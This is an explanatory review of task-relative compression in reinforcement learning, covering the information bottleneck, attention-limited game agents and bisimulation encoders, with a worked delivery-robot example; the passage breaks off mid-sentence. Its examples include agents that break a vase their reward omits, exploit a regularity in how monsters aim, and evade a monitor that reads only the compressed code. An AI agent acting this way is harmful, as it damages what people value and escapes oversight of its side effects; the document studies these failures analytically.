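# Does perceiving only what a task needs leave agents blind to side effects and distribution shift?

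## What an agent keeps and discards when it perceives only what its task needs

Task-relative compression means keeping in an agent's internal state only the information that its reward or task depends on. The idea comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication. It has since spread to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and to the study of how animals and people make decisions with limited brains. Such an agent needs less memory and computation, and background clutter distracts it less. But people may care about some of the variables it drops, and others may start to matter to the task when conditions change. The harm depends on which variable is missing and where, and in small cases it can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

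Take a robot that delivers parcels to one of two rooms. The robot is an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions. The state, S, covers everything about its world: which room the parcel is for, whether a vase stands in the corridor, whether clouds are passing outside. An action, A, is here a choice of room and route. The reward is a number that scores each action in each state, and it defines the task. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The robot never meets the state directly. Its sensors produce an observation, O; an encoder (a function, usually a learned one) turns the observation into a shorter internal summary, the representation Z; and the robot picks its action from Z alone. So whatever the robot knows travels along a chain:

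S → O → Z → A

Information theory puts a size on what gets through. The entropy H of a variable is the uncertainty about it in bits, and a fair coin has one bit. The mutual information between state and action is

I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S),

the amount by which knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the action. A robot that goes to the left room whatever the label on the parcel has I(S;A) = 0. If it always goes to the right address, and the two rooms are equally likely, I(S;A) is one bit. The quantity is symmetric, so it is also what an onlooker could learn about the state by watching the robot.

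### How little an agent can get away with knowing

Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues, in *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies*, treat information about the world as relevant only if it can guide action. Salge and Polani (2014), in *Don't Believe Everything You Hear; Preserving Relevant Information by Discarding Social Information*, give the plainest version of the definition. The relevant information for a reward level u is

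RI(u) = min I(S;A), over all policies whose average reward is at least u.

*A space of goals* (2021) defines the same minimum using long-run action values instead of immediate pay-offs, which suits reinforcement learning. An optimal agent needs zero bits if one action is best in every state, and the full entropy of the state, H(S), if every state has its own best action.

Polani and colleagues describe an agent with two states and two actions, where action 1 is best in state 1 and both actions are equally good in state 2. A policy that chooses at random in state 2 has to tell the states apart, but one that always takes action 1 earns the same reward without any information about the state. Minimising I(S;A), the mutual information between state and action, among equally rewarding policies therefore removes every distinction that makes no difference to reward, including those that somebody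 else might have wanted the agent to make.

An agent can discard more information if it accepts slightly less than the best reward. The same paper gives the example of a quiz show with two doors. If one door hides 100,000 and the other nothing, choosing the better door takes one bit of information. If the doors hide 100,000 and 99,999, always choosing the better one still takes one bit, but a contestant willing to give up one unit of reward needs almost no information. The delivery robot needs one bit to deliver correctly every time, about 0.53 bits to be correct 90% of the time, and none to be correct 50% of the time.

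An agent can sometimes discard much of the information an optimal strategy uses and still do almost as well. Polani and colleagues modelled a colony of cells that must reach a threshold size before it can reproduce. At each step the colony commits some cells to growth. These cells double with a probability below one half and otherwise die, while the rest dwindle at a fixed rate. When that rate was one half, the optimal strategy used about 4.84 bits of information about the colony's size and gave an average success probability of about 0.28. A softened strategy used 1.73 bits, nearly two thirds less, and still averaged about 0.27.

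Agents also have practical reasons to compress what they perceive. Fox and Tishby (2015), in *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents*, point out that a full record of what an agent might believe about the world grows exponentially with the number of world states, and a full record of what it has seen can grow exponentially with time, so some selection is unavoidable. Polani (2011), in *An Informational Perspective on How the Embodiment Can Relieve Cognitive Burden*, argues that because processing information uses resources, evolution should favour organisms that need to process little of it. In psychology, Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, define the complexity of a policy as I(S;A), the mutual information between states and actions. They cite earlier experiments in which most people used simpler policies than the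 ones that maximise reward, since complex policies take more memory and time.

Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, argue that abstraction results from limited capacity. In their smallest example, an agent faces two equally likely tasks. One action scores 1 in the first task and 0 in the second, another does the reverse, and a third scores 0.7 in both. When the penalty for processing information is low, the agent picks the better action for each task every time and averages 1. As the penalty rises, it sometimes picks the wrong one, and above a certain penalty it stops distinguishing the tasks and always takes the 0.7 action.

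Relevant information is only the minimum that must pass from the world to the action, so none of this proves that the agent has discarded anything. An agent could store a perfect picture of the corridor in memory and still follow a one-bit policy. It loses variables only if something also compresses its representation Z towards that minimum.

### Squeezing the representation

The standard way to do the squeezing is the information bottleneck. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, start from a signal X and a second variable Y that determines what counts as relevant in X. They look for a representation Z of X that minimises

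I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term penalizes everything Z retains about the signal. The second rewards what Z retains about the target Y, weighted by β. At β = 0 the optimal code lumps every signal together, and as β grows the code becomes arbitrarily detailed. The running example is speech. A transcript takes far fewer bits than the sound wave and keeps all the words, but it loses the speaker's voice. If Y were the speaker's identity instead of the words, the transcript would be a terrible code for the same signal.

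For an agent, X is the observation and Y is whatever the reward depends on. The ideal is a minimal sufficient representation Z, as defined in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017). Z is sufficient for Y if it keeps all the information X has about Y, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). It is minimal if I(X;Z) is the smallest among all sufficient representations. *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017) applies both conditions to control and gives saving resources as the reason for requiring minimality.

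In the 2017 work on invariance, a nuisance is any variable that affects the observation but carries no information about the task. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) notes that a code that is both minimal and sufficient is invariant to all nuisances. If the code Z still carried information about a nuisance, a smaller code could leave it out and predict Y equally well, so Z would not be minimal. Engineers usually see this invariance as the main benefit, but it also means that a family heirloom is as much a nuisance as flickering light on the wall if the reward omits both.

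Real encoders only approximate the ideal. Most probability distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic, and *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) presents the information bottleneck as the practical substitute. A trained network may well retain traces of variables the task doesn't need, and only measurement can show whether it does.

Whether a representation is sufficient also depends on the reward. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) make this dependence explicit in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* In their terms, a representation aliases two states when it gives both the same code. It is sufficient for a set of reward functions if, for every reward in the set, the optimal policy is the same in any two states it aliases. Their motivating example is a self-driving car whose representation leaves out the colour of the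 stoplight. Adding a second reward to the set can make a representation insufficient even if it was sufficient for the first.

Rakelly and colleagues also prove that a representation passes the test for every reward that depends on the state if it keeps whatever helps to predict the next representation from the current one and the action. Such a representation can still drop noise that is independent from one moment to the next, but it has to keep things that persist, which would include most vases. *Information theoretic approach to interactive learning* (Still, 2009) had proposed a related objective that trades predictive power against complexity and uses no reward. Rakelly and colleagues count it as a weakness that predictive representations keep everything predictable that the agent observes, whether or not any task needs it.

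### Why later processing cannot bring a variable back

Suppose the encoder has dropped the vase completely, so that Z has the same distribution with a vase in the corridor as without one. Write V for the presence of the vase. Then I(V;Z) = 0, and no cleverness further down the chain can help. The general result is the data processing inequality: if V influences Z only through O, then

I(V;Z) ≤ I(V;O).

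The information that O and Z jointly carry about V can be written in two ways. It equals I(V;O) + I(V;Z|O), where the second term is zero because Z depends on V only through O. It also equals I(V;Z) + I(V;O|Z), where the second term cannot be negative. Therefore I(V;Z) ≤ I(V;O). The same argument applies to the next link, so I(V;A) ≤ I(V;Z). If I(V;Z) is zero, then I(V;A) is also zero, and an agent working from Z will choose its routes independently of the vase, even with a bigger policy network, more computing time, or a better planner.

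The inequality covers only processing of Z, so it no longer applies if a new sensor, a second look at the raw camera image, or a word from a bystander opens another path from V to A. The result also depends on how V relates to the variables that survive. If vases stood only on the way to the left room, the room bit would carry information about vases, and the robot could avoid some of them without seeing any. This would work only as long as the correlation held. A shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in general, has the same weakness.

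### Unsensed, erased and unused variables

A robot that breaks a vase may have failed at any of three stages. The vase is unsensed if, for example, the camera points at the ceiling, so that I(V;O) = 0. It is erased if the camera shows it but the encoder drops it, so that I(V;O) > 0 but I(V;Z) = 0. It is unused if a small trained decoder could recover it from Z but the robot's choice of action does not depend on it.

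An agent that never sensed a vase can behave just like one that sensed it but erased the information, or one that kept the information but didn't use it. Fox and Tishby treat lack of observability and lack of attention together because in both cases the agent's internal state is independent of the event, so its actions are too, and it may do worse than it could have. But each case needs a different fix. An unsensed vase needs a better sensor, an erased one needs a new encoder, and an unused one needs only a policy that acts on the information the agent already has. Robotics theory separates the first two as design problems. In *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies*, Sakcak, Weinstein and colleagues (2025) model the sensor as one mapping and the robot's internal filter as another. They first fix the sensor and ask which filters can support a given policy, then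 fix the filter and ask which sensors can.

Some recent systems deliberately keep information that is irrelevant to the task. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what follows from each action. It sorts the model's representation into four groups by whether the agent can control the content and whether the reward depends on it. A reward predictor takes only the two reward-relevant groups as input, but all four together must reconstruct the original, so the training penalises losing the rest. The predictor therefore mostly ignores a changed background, but that information can probably still be recovered from the representation. Planning did not suffer. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert scores 1, the model scored 0.199 on ten familiar tasks, against 0.175 for the model it started from, and 0.307 against 0.246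 on altered versions of six of them. These scores are low in absolute terms, and the separation is incomplete because the reward head used for planning has access to the whole representation.

### Clouds and vases

Ignored variables also differ in whether the agent can change them. In *Denoised MDPs*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with a person who opens a curtain to let in sunlight. The curtain is controllable and relevant to the goal, the weather is relevant but not controllable, and a plane crossing the sky is neither. A bird on the windowsill, which the moving curtain scares away, is controllable but irrelevant. Their method keeps only information that is both controllable and relevant. They write that information like the bird "can be safely discarded" because it does not affect the objective.

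"Safely" here means without losing reward, and in that sense the claim is correct. The plane corresponds to the clouds outside the delivery robot's window and the bird to the vase, but ignoring the clouds carries a different risk from ignoring the vase. The robot cannot affect the clouds, so ignoring them is harmless until the world changes in a way that makes them matter. For example, the building might get a skylight, and heavy cloud would then leave the camera in the dark. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions an agent was trained in and those it is used in. The robot can break the vase on its first day, in the same conditions it trained in, and still collect full reward. This is a side effect, a change the agent makes to the world that its objective does not cover.

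Wang and colleagues allow an agent to drop an uncontrollable variable, such as the clouds, only if it evolves on its own, does not influence the things the agent controls, and at most adds something to the reward. A sailor could not drop the wind, because it moves the boat. *CF-JEPA* (2026), another recent world model, aims for planning that stays reliable when the uncontrollable part of the scene varies, and has similar stated limits. It handles stray background pixels and noise, but could not capture something that interferes with the task directly, such as an object blocking the view.

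The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), where a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) has a similar game in which an agent earns reward for reaching a goal. The shortest path pushes a box to a spot where the agent can never move it back, while a slightly longer path keeps the move reversible. An objective that names only the goal gives no weight to what happens to the box. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) points out that some side effects are unavoidable if the task is to get done, but the agents in these examples could avoid theirs by taking a longer route.

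### The delivery robot, with numbers

The parcel is equally likely to be for either room, and delivering it to the right one earns 1 point. A vase stands in the short corridor with probability p, independently of which room is right. A robot that takes the short corridor when the vase is there breaks it, a loss of 1 point for people. The long route avoids the corridor but carries a penalty of 0.2 points.

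Suppose the reward covers delivery and the detour but omits the vase. The best policy is then to read the label and always take the short corridor. This policy needs exactly one bit, which identifies the room, so a minimal encoder keeps that bit and discards any information about the vase. The robot earns the highest possible reward, while people lose p per delivery on average.

Someone notices the broken vase and adds a penalty of 1 for breakage to the reward, but leaves the one-bit encoder in place. The robot now has a reason to avoid vases but cannot tell when one is there. Polani calls an agent "blind" if it follows the same policy in every state, and in the corridor this robot is blind. It loses 0.2 if it always takes the long route, p if it always takes the short one, and something in between if it mixes the two. A robot that can see the vase takes the long route only when the vase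 is there and loses 0.2p.

At p = 0.5, the blind robot does best by always taking the long route. It loses 0.2 per delivery, while a sighted robot would lose 0.1. Like the 0.7 action from Genewein and Braun, the long route is tolerable every time but wasteful half the time. At p = 0.1, the blind robot does best by always taking the short corridor, where it breaks a vase in one of every ten deliveries. It loses 0.1 per delivery, while the sighted robot loses 0.02.

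| Reward | Encoder | Resulting policy | Loss at p = 0.1 | Loss at p = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omits the vase | Erases the vase | Always short | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Omits the vase | Keeps the vase | Always short | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Penalises breakage | Erases the vase | Always short at p = 0.1, always long at p = 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Penalises breakage | Keeps the vase | Long only when the vase is there | 0.02 | 0.1 |

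Improving the encoder alone does not help at either value of p. The robot now represents the vase but still drives through it, because its reward gives it no reason to give up 0.2 for a detour. Correcting the reward alone helps at p = 0.5, where the robot takes the detour every time. At p = 0.1, the robot takes the same route and breaks the vase as often as before, but its score now drops when it does. An impact measure, which penalizes an agent for how much it changes the world, would have the same problem if its designer computed it from Z.

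The two faults have a common origin. The encoder dropped the vase because the reward omitted it, and bisimulation, a method that merges states whenever their rewards and transitions agree, would drop it for the same reason. In the terms of Rakelly and colleagues, the one-bit code is sufficient for the delivery reward but insufficient for any set of rewards that includes the penalty. Retraining the encoder with the corrected reward would fix both faults, but editing the reward of a finished system does not.

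A blind robot trained with the penalty at p = 0.1 learns to take the short corridor. If it is then moved to a building with more vases, where p = 0.5, its loss rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per delivery, which is worse than the 0.2 it would lose by always detouring. Half the parcels still produce the code for the left room and half the code for the right, so a monitor that reads only Z can't detect the change. If the robot still receives the penalty signal and is still learning, falling rewards could push it to switch to the long route. Without that signal, it keeps taking the short corridor. The sighted robot's loss also rises, from 0.02 to 0.1, but it needs no retraining because its rule of detouring only around actual vases is the best rule at any p.

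Seeing the vase also takes capacity. The sighted policy needs one bit for the room plus the entropy of the vase, about 1.47 bits in all at p = 0.1 and 2 bits at p = 0.5. Polani and colleagues distinguish the amount of information, in bits, from its value, in units of reward. At p = 0.1, the extra 0.47 bits are worth 0.08 per delivery. If more than about 0.17 is deducted from the robot's reward for each bit it uses, full sight loses more reward than it saves, and an agent that correctly maximises the corrected reward minus this deduction will leave out at least some information about the vase. Seeing the vase is most valuable at p = 0.2, where the short and long routes are equally bad for a blind robot and sight is worth 0.16 per delivery. This value falls to zero as vases become either very rare or certain.

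## A racing agent that sees ten patches of the screen

Not seeing vases causes problems for the delivery robot, but not seeing clouds does no harm as long as they don't affect its work, and may even help. If information about a repainted wall never reaches the part of an agent that picks actions, the new paint can't disrupt those actions. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, built a small game-playing agent on this principle, then changed the scenery and measured how well it still played. They liken its narrow view to inattentional blindness, in which people miss things in plain sight because their attention is elsewhere. For example, a driver watching for a gap between cars may fail to notice a cyclist. In people, this blindness comes with the ability to stay on a task without distraction, which Tang and colleagues wanted to give a machine.

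### From 529 patches to ten

In CarRacing, one of the two games, the agent steers a car around a randomly generated track, viewed from above. It loses 0.1 points per time step and gains 1,000/n points for each of the n track tiles it visits, so an agent that covers the whole track in 900 steps scores 910. An average above 900 over 100 runs counts as solving the game.

At every step the agent shrinks the screen to 96 by 96 pixels and slides a 7-by-7 window across it, four pixels at a time. This gives 529 overlapping patches of 147 numbers each (49 pixels in three colours). Two small learned matrices, W_k and W_q, then reduce each patch to a "key" and a "query" of four numbers apiece. With the patches stacked as the rows of a matrix X, the agent computes

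A = softmax( (X W_k)(X W_q)ᵀ / √147 ).

This is a simplified form of self-attention, the operation at the core of modern language models. The softmax makes each row of A add up to 1, so row i shows how patch i's attention is divided among all the patches. The sum of column j is the total attention patch j receives. The agent selects the ten patches with the highest totals and passes only the coordinates of their centres (20 numbers), not their contents, to the controller. The controller, a recurrent network (one with a memory of earlier steps) of 16 units, sets the steering, accelerator and brake.

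The agent has 3,667 adjustable parameters, 1,184 in the attention stage and 2,483 in the controller, while a rival agent in the same tests has about 4.7 million. The usual gradient-based training doesn't work with picking a top ten, because each patch is either selected or not. Tang and colleagues therefore used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries 256 variants per generation and shifts the search towards those that score best.

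Choosing one position out of 529 takes about 9 bits, so the controller receives at most about 90 bits per frame, compared with roughly 221,000 in the shrunken image. It receives only positions, never colours or shapes. It can drive only because the selected positions mark the same kind of thing from frame to frame, usually the edge of the road. The attention stage reads all 529 patches and scores them again each frame. A patch outside the top ten is therefore dropped only for that frame, and anything on the screen can affect the driving if its patch scores high enough.

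### New scenery, no retraining

Tang and colleagues ran the trained agent for 100 episodes in each altered game. In CarRacing, they shifted the colours of the road and grass, put black bars down both sides of the screen, or added a red blob. In DoomTakeCover, they raised the walls, changed the floor texture, or hung a block of text in the air. DoomTakeCover gives a point for every step the agent survives while monsters throw fireballs at it, and 750 points counts as solving the game.

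| Game and change | Ten patches | World model | Genetic algorithm | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CarRacing, original | 914 | 901 | 859 | 865 |
| Changed colours | 866 | 655 | 442 | 505 |
| Side bars | 900 | 166 | 675 | 615 |
| Red blob | 898 | 446 | 833 | 855 |
| Doom, original | 1,125 | 959 | | |
| Higher walls | 934 | 243 | | |
| New floor texture | 1,120 | 218 | | |
| Hovering text | 1,035 | 240 | | |

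The world-model agent also compresses what it sees, but its encoder learned to keep whatever helps to redraw the whole picture. Tang and colleagues suggest that the code probably includes details that matter for redrawing but not for driving, and that changes to those details mislead the controller. The genetic-algorithm agent's results partly support this explanation. It has the same architecture, but evolution trained all of it for game score. It held up much better than the world-model agent against the bars and the blob, but did worse with the changed colours.

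The blob test is weak evidence that the ten-patch limit itself helps, because PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method with an ordinary image network and no such limit, lost only 10 points to the blob. The colour and bar tests show a clearer difference between the agents. Doom scores vary so much between episodes (a standard deviation of nearly 600 for the ten-patch agent) that the ten-patch agent's drop with the hovering text could be chance, but the world-model agent lost about three quarters of its score every time.

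Tang and colleagues allowed only changes that did not alter the core task or remove critical information. They placed the blob where it would hide less of the road, and the text where it covered nothing important. They acknowledge that the changes "are catered to attention-based methods", and that their agent might do as badly as others, or worse, if the objects it relies on looked different. So the good scores come only from distribution shifts in things the agent was right to ignore. They don't show what happens when a variable it ignores begins to matter. They also don't measure side effects, because CarRacing contains no object, such as a vase, that the car could damage without lowering its score.

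### When the wrong patches win

The agent failed under harsher changes. When Tang and colleagues drew a fake lane beside the real one, the car crossed over and drove on the fake one. The two lanes were different colours, but the controller receives only positions, so it could not use the difference. When videos replaced the grass, the car stopped while the attention stage picked out a cat with a white belly. When random noise replaced the grass, the average score was −58, compared with −100 for a car that visits no tiles in 1,000 steps.

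They also trained new agents from scratch on the noisy background. These agents attended only to patches of noise, presumably working out where the road was from where the noise was missing. On this background, agents that saw fewer patches did worse, averaging 452 with five patches, 577 with ten and 660 with twenty.

In *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, Tang and Ha (2021), who also worked on the ten-patch agent, replaced the grass with four different pictures, and the agent's score fell from 901 to −81, −57, −107 and −56. They then added a layer in front that processes the patches regardless of their order. The new agent scored 801 on the normal track and 646, 503, 661 and 171 on the pictures. Both agents selected only ten items, so the size of the bottleneck alone does not explain the difference. The new layer also used greyscale images and the changes between successive frames, either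 of which may have contributed to the improvement.

The selector is the weak point because it has to process the entire image, including the parts it should ignore, and its training doesn't guarantee a sensible choice on an unfamiliar image. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, call this a paradox, since removing information helps an agent generalise only if the removal itself generalises. They trained agents on 200 levels of each of ten games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically, and tested them on unseen levels. Adding a learned mask over the pixels to an attention network lowered its average score in six of the ten games, though often only slightly. Their own method decides separately for each pair of image features whether one can influence the other, and allows only about 5% of the possible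 paths through the network. This method scored higher than the unmasked network in all ten games.

The gain depended on how much of the screen the agent needs to see. In dodgeball, where the player's immediate surroundings are nearly enough, the score on unseen levels rose from 3.85 to 10.95. In maze, where the right turn may depend on almost any part of the picture, it rose from 4.88 to 5.41. The sparse agent improved much more on the maze levels used for training, from 5.78 to 9.77.

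### A Doom player that ignores the fireballs

An agent can also ignore a variable that looks essential. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, Pinto and Tavares (2025) repeated the ten-patch experiments with a smaller training budget and compared them with an agent that splits the image into regions of similar colour and passes on the position of only one. In CarRacing the one-region agent scored 910, against 889 for ten patches. In Doom it scored 931 against 959, a difference that was not statistically significant, even though it ignored the fireballs. It tracked the rightmost monster and moved left and right in a steady rhythm. The monsters aim at where the player is standing, so constant movement is enough to dodge most shots.

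Judged by reward, this agent did not need to see the fireballs. But its rhythm depends on how the monsters aim, and if they began to aim ahead of a moving target, the agent could not see the fireballs to react to them. Pinto and Tavares did not test the agent in altered games. A version that passed along ten regions scored 1,193 and appeared to react more to the fireballs.

The original racing agent relies on a similar regularity. Most of the patches it chooses lie on the left edge of the road, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the car always driving anticlockwise round a closed loop.

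### Charging for each bit

A limit of ten patches is the same on an empty straight as on a sharp bend. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, charge the agent for information instead, so that it can take more when more is worth having. An encoder φ turns each state s into a random code z, and a second network, m, predicts the next code from the current code and action. The agent then maximises its total reward with a charge deducted at every step:

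r(s_t, a_t) − λ [ log φ(z_{t+1} | s_{t+1}) − log m(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t) ].

On average, the bracket measures how much information the new observation gives the agent beyond what it had already predicted. If the prediction was perfect, the two terms cancel and the observation adds no penalty. λ is the penalty per bit, and training raises it whenever the agent exceeds its information limit. The method amounts to an information bottleneck on whole sequences of observations.

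With prediction, an agent needs much less information from its observations. On a simulated walking task with a limit of 0.3 bits per observation, the method earned 3,562 points. A recurrent network with a standard bottleneck earned 1,978, and bottlenecks that treat each observation separately earned about 530.

The agent can also use fewer bits by avoiding situations that are hard to predict. In a driving simulator, the compressed policies overtook fewer cars and left longer gaps. Bit use rose when another car was within 15 metres, and the compressed driver kept more than 30 metres away. Compression seems to produce caution as a by-product here, but the caution depended on the reward. The agent in the overtaking task often crashed at first, and Eysenbach and colleagues added a penalty of 50 points per crash. If collisions didn't reduce its reward, an agent could save the same bits by ignoring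 the other cars.

They tested robustness by training and testing the agents in different conditions. In one test they deleted each observation with some probability, from zero up to one, and the agent filled the gaps with its own predictions. They used a simulated running robot limited to 0.1 bits per observation and a walking robot limited to 3 bits, and neither had encountered missing observations in training. With nothing missing, all the methods did about equally well, but the compressed agents did better than the others as more observations were deleted. A theorem also limits how much an agent can lose by acting on predictions alone. If it may use C units of information over an episode, its return falls by at most √(C/2) times the best possible return. This guarantees nothing when C is 2 or more, because the agent could then lose the entire return.

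Eysenbach and colleagues also let an adversary make small changes to the physical state of a simulated four-legged robot. Robots that used 3 or more bits per observation flipped over, while those that used fewer stayed upright. Compressed policies also coped better when the robot's body parts were heavier or their surfaces more slippery. Weight and friction affect the task, unlike a red blob beside a racetrack, so these results extend the case for compression beyond ignoring irrelevant scenery. However, the changes had to be much larger than in earlier work, because ordinary policies already withstood the usual ones. Policies that use few bits also often get less reward in training, and the researchers think this drawback probably cannot be removed.

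### Newer tests with clutter

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms that attention and masking help against visual clutter, but with drawbacks. In *TaskSense*, Islam and Huber (2026) put a learned attention filter in front of DreamerV3, a widely used world-model agent. With random photographic backgrounds, the average score over six tasks rose from 397 to 490. With plain backgrounds, the average fell from 777 to 708, and the score on the hardest running task fell from 724 to 474. The agents apparently learned with the photographs already present, so the experiment tests how well they learn in clutter rather than how they handle it for the first time.

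Robot experiments come closer to the original question. In *MaskWAM* (2026), a real robot trained to predict masks of the relevant objects succeeded in 90.4% of trials with unfamiliar objects lying around, compared with 52.9% for a rival system. The rival also received a mask as a prompt, so the gap does not show the effect of using masks versus not using them. *Mask World Model* (2026) reports that a robot was more robust to visual changes when its predictions passed through object masks, based on four real tasks with 20 trials per task.

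*Robust Bimanual Vision-Language-Action Models via Embarrassingly Simple Modality Masking* (2026) tests a controller for a two-armed robot that had parts of its input hidden only during training. In simulated scenes with random changes, success rose by 11.4 percentage points, but only to 15.1%. In unchanged scenes, it rose from 41.0% to 62.7%. Since the finished controller gets its full input, the benefit comes from training with missing information, not from a permanently narrower view.

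An agent with a narrow view can also fail if it has no good signal for where to look. In *Gaze on the Prize* (2025), an agent with a movable point of focus was worse at pushing an object through clutter than an agent without one. The agent with the movable focus succeeded only after its designers added a training signal that compares situations by the reward that followed.

None of these comparisons measures what happens when something outside the mask turns out to matter. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) addresses that risk in its design. A distractor can change much of an image without changing the right action, while a small obstacle in the arm's path changes few pixels but requires a different movement. The system therefore uses masks as "prompts, not filters," pointing the encoder to the relevant objects while keeping the rest of the scene in the image.

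## Encoders and planning models trained only to predict reward

The ten-patch agent discards most of the screen because its designers limited how much of it the agent could use. Other methods set no such limit and use the reward to determine which situations an agent can treat as the same. These methods nearly match the basic definition of task-relative compression, and theorems describe what information their codes keep, at least when training works perfectly.

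### States that pay the same

These methods are based on bisimulation, a concept from the theory of concurrent programs. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to each group of bisimilar states. The definition must be recursive because a difference between states that doesn't affect reward now may affect it ten steps later.

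The exact relation is brittle, because a tiny change in one reward can split a group in two. Researchers therefore use a distance, the bisimulation metric:

d(s_i, s_j) = max over a of [ (1 − c) |R(s_i, a) − R(s_j, a)| + c W( P(·|s_i, a), P(·|s_j, a) ) ].

Here R is the reward, P(·|s, a) is the distribution of next states, and c, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the future. W is the Wasserstein or "earth mover's" distance, the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance d between bisimilar states is zero.

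The delivery robot's original reward depends only on the parcel and the detour. Let D be the largest distance between any two states that differ only in the vase. Each action earns the same reward in both states, so the first term is zero. The next states also differ at most in the vase, so W is at most D. Therefore D ≤ cD, and since c is below 1, D must be zero. If a designer adds the penalty of 1 for breakage, taking the short corridor earns 1 less when the vase is there, and the distance becomes at least 1 − c.

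### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned the metric into a way of training encoders on camera images. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), takes pairs of remembered moments i and j, with codes z, rewards r and actions a, and minimises

J(φ) = ( ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ W₂( P̂(z_i, a_i), P̂(z_j, a_j) ) )².

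P̂ is a learned network that predicts the next code as a bell curve, γ is a discount factor a little below 1, and W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance with a simple formula for bell curves. If the two rewards differ by 0.2, the predicted next codes are 1 apart, and γ is 0.99, training moves the two present codes towards a distance of 0.2 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.19. Two frames with the same reward and the same predicted next codes should get the same code, however different they look.

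Taking the maximum over all actions is impractical with images, so DBC compares two states only under the actions the agent took. If a vase stands in the corridor half the time, the blind delivery robot with the corrected reward always detours. It then earns the same reward with and without the vase, so the distance between the two states is again zero, and training does not push the encoder to tell them apart. Retraining the encoder on a corrected reward therefore makes it represent the vase again only if the robot keeps trying the short corridor. In practice, DBC's agents do explore at random, so some difference between the states would probably remain.

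Zhang and colleagues first tested DBC on simulated robots that walk, run or spin an object with a finger. DBC had no advantage against plain backgrounds, where SLAC, an agent that learns by reconstructing its camera images, generally scored best. When the researchers put moving coloured circles behind the robot, the other methods' scores began to fall while DBC's stayed level. DBC did substantially better than the rest when the background showed natural videos. An encoder trained only with circles still ignored the background when videos replaced them.

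The next test used a driving simulator, where clouds, buildings and the time of day fill most of the view. The car had 50 simulated seconds to get as far as it could along a highway with 20 other vehicles. The method was compared with SAC (soft actor-critic) and DeepMDP. SAC is a standard method that learns a policy and its expected rewards, in this case directly from the images. DeepMDP also learns to predict the reward and its own encoding of the next state.

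| After 100,000 training steps | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that reached 100 metres | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Average distance (metres) | 123 | 107 | 179 |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |
| Average steering | 16.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |

These agents drive poorly. Three quarters of DBC's runs ended short of 100 metres, so a minority of long runs must account for most of the average distance. DBC also crashed harder than DeepMDP, which is unsurprising given the reward. The reward adds the metres travelled and subtracts 0.0001 times the impulse of any collision, so a collision of 10,000 newton-seconds cancels the reward for one metre of travel. If the table's crash intensities are in the same unit, the gap between DBC and DeepMDP is equivalent to about seven centimetres of travel. Crashing does hinder the car's further progress, but the reward differs little between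 a hard crash and a light one, so training on it does little to make an encoder distinguish them.

Zhang and colleagues also plotted the codes and found that obstacles on the right were encoded in the same region whether they were dark walls, bright cars or trucks. They call these differences irrelevant to the task, which is true for this reward. But an overseer (a person or system that judges or corrects the agent) would presumably care a lot whether an obstacle had people in it.

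### Causal ancestors of reward

The causal ancestors of reward are the variables that influence present or future reward, directly or through other variables. Zhang and colleagues prove that if an agent groups its observations by the exact bisimulation metric, the groups keep the causal ancestors of reward and nothing else. This is because, as with the vase, a variable with no path to reward never makes the first term of the metric positive, at this step or any later one.

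This helps with some kinds of distribution shift. Nightfall changes nearly every pixel but no ancestor of the driving reward, so a perfect code would stay the same. The code also works for any new reward whose ancestors are all ancestors of the old reward. Zhang and colleagues tested this by freezing an encoder trained on a walking reward and training two new policies on top of it, one for standing and one for running, and both learned. They add that the code would not work for picking up objects, because objects are unlikely to be ancestors of a walking reward, so the encoder would ignore them.

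The same applies to a vase whose breaking never affects reward. An ideal encoder erases it, so a designer who later wants the robot to protect vases has to retrain the encoder, or train it from the start with a safety cost as a second target. The encoder keeps a vase heavy enough to stop the wheels, because it influences future reward, but drops one that the robot can knock aside without slowing down, which is the one most likely to end up broken. The theorem also doesn't cover shifts that turn an irrelevant variable into an ancestor of reward, such as when a walking robot moves to a room where loose objects can trip it.

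RePo learns such a code without bisimulation. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) describes it as maximising the information that the representation carries about all future rewards while minimising the information it carries about the observation. This is the information bottleneck with future reward as the target.

### Sparse rewards and a large retest

A reward can only shape a code if it varies. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, prove that with deterministic transitions the average distance between states, measured under the agent's own policy, is

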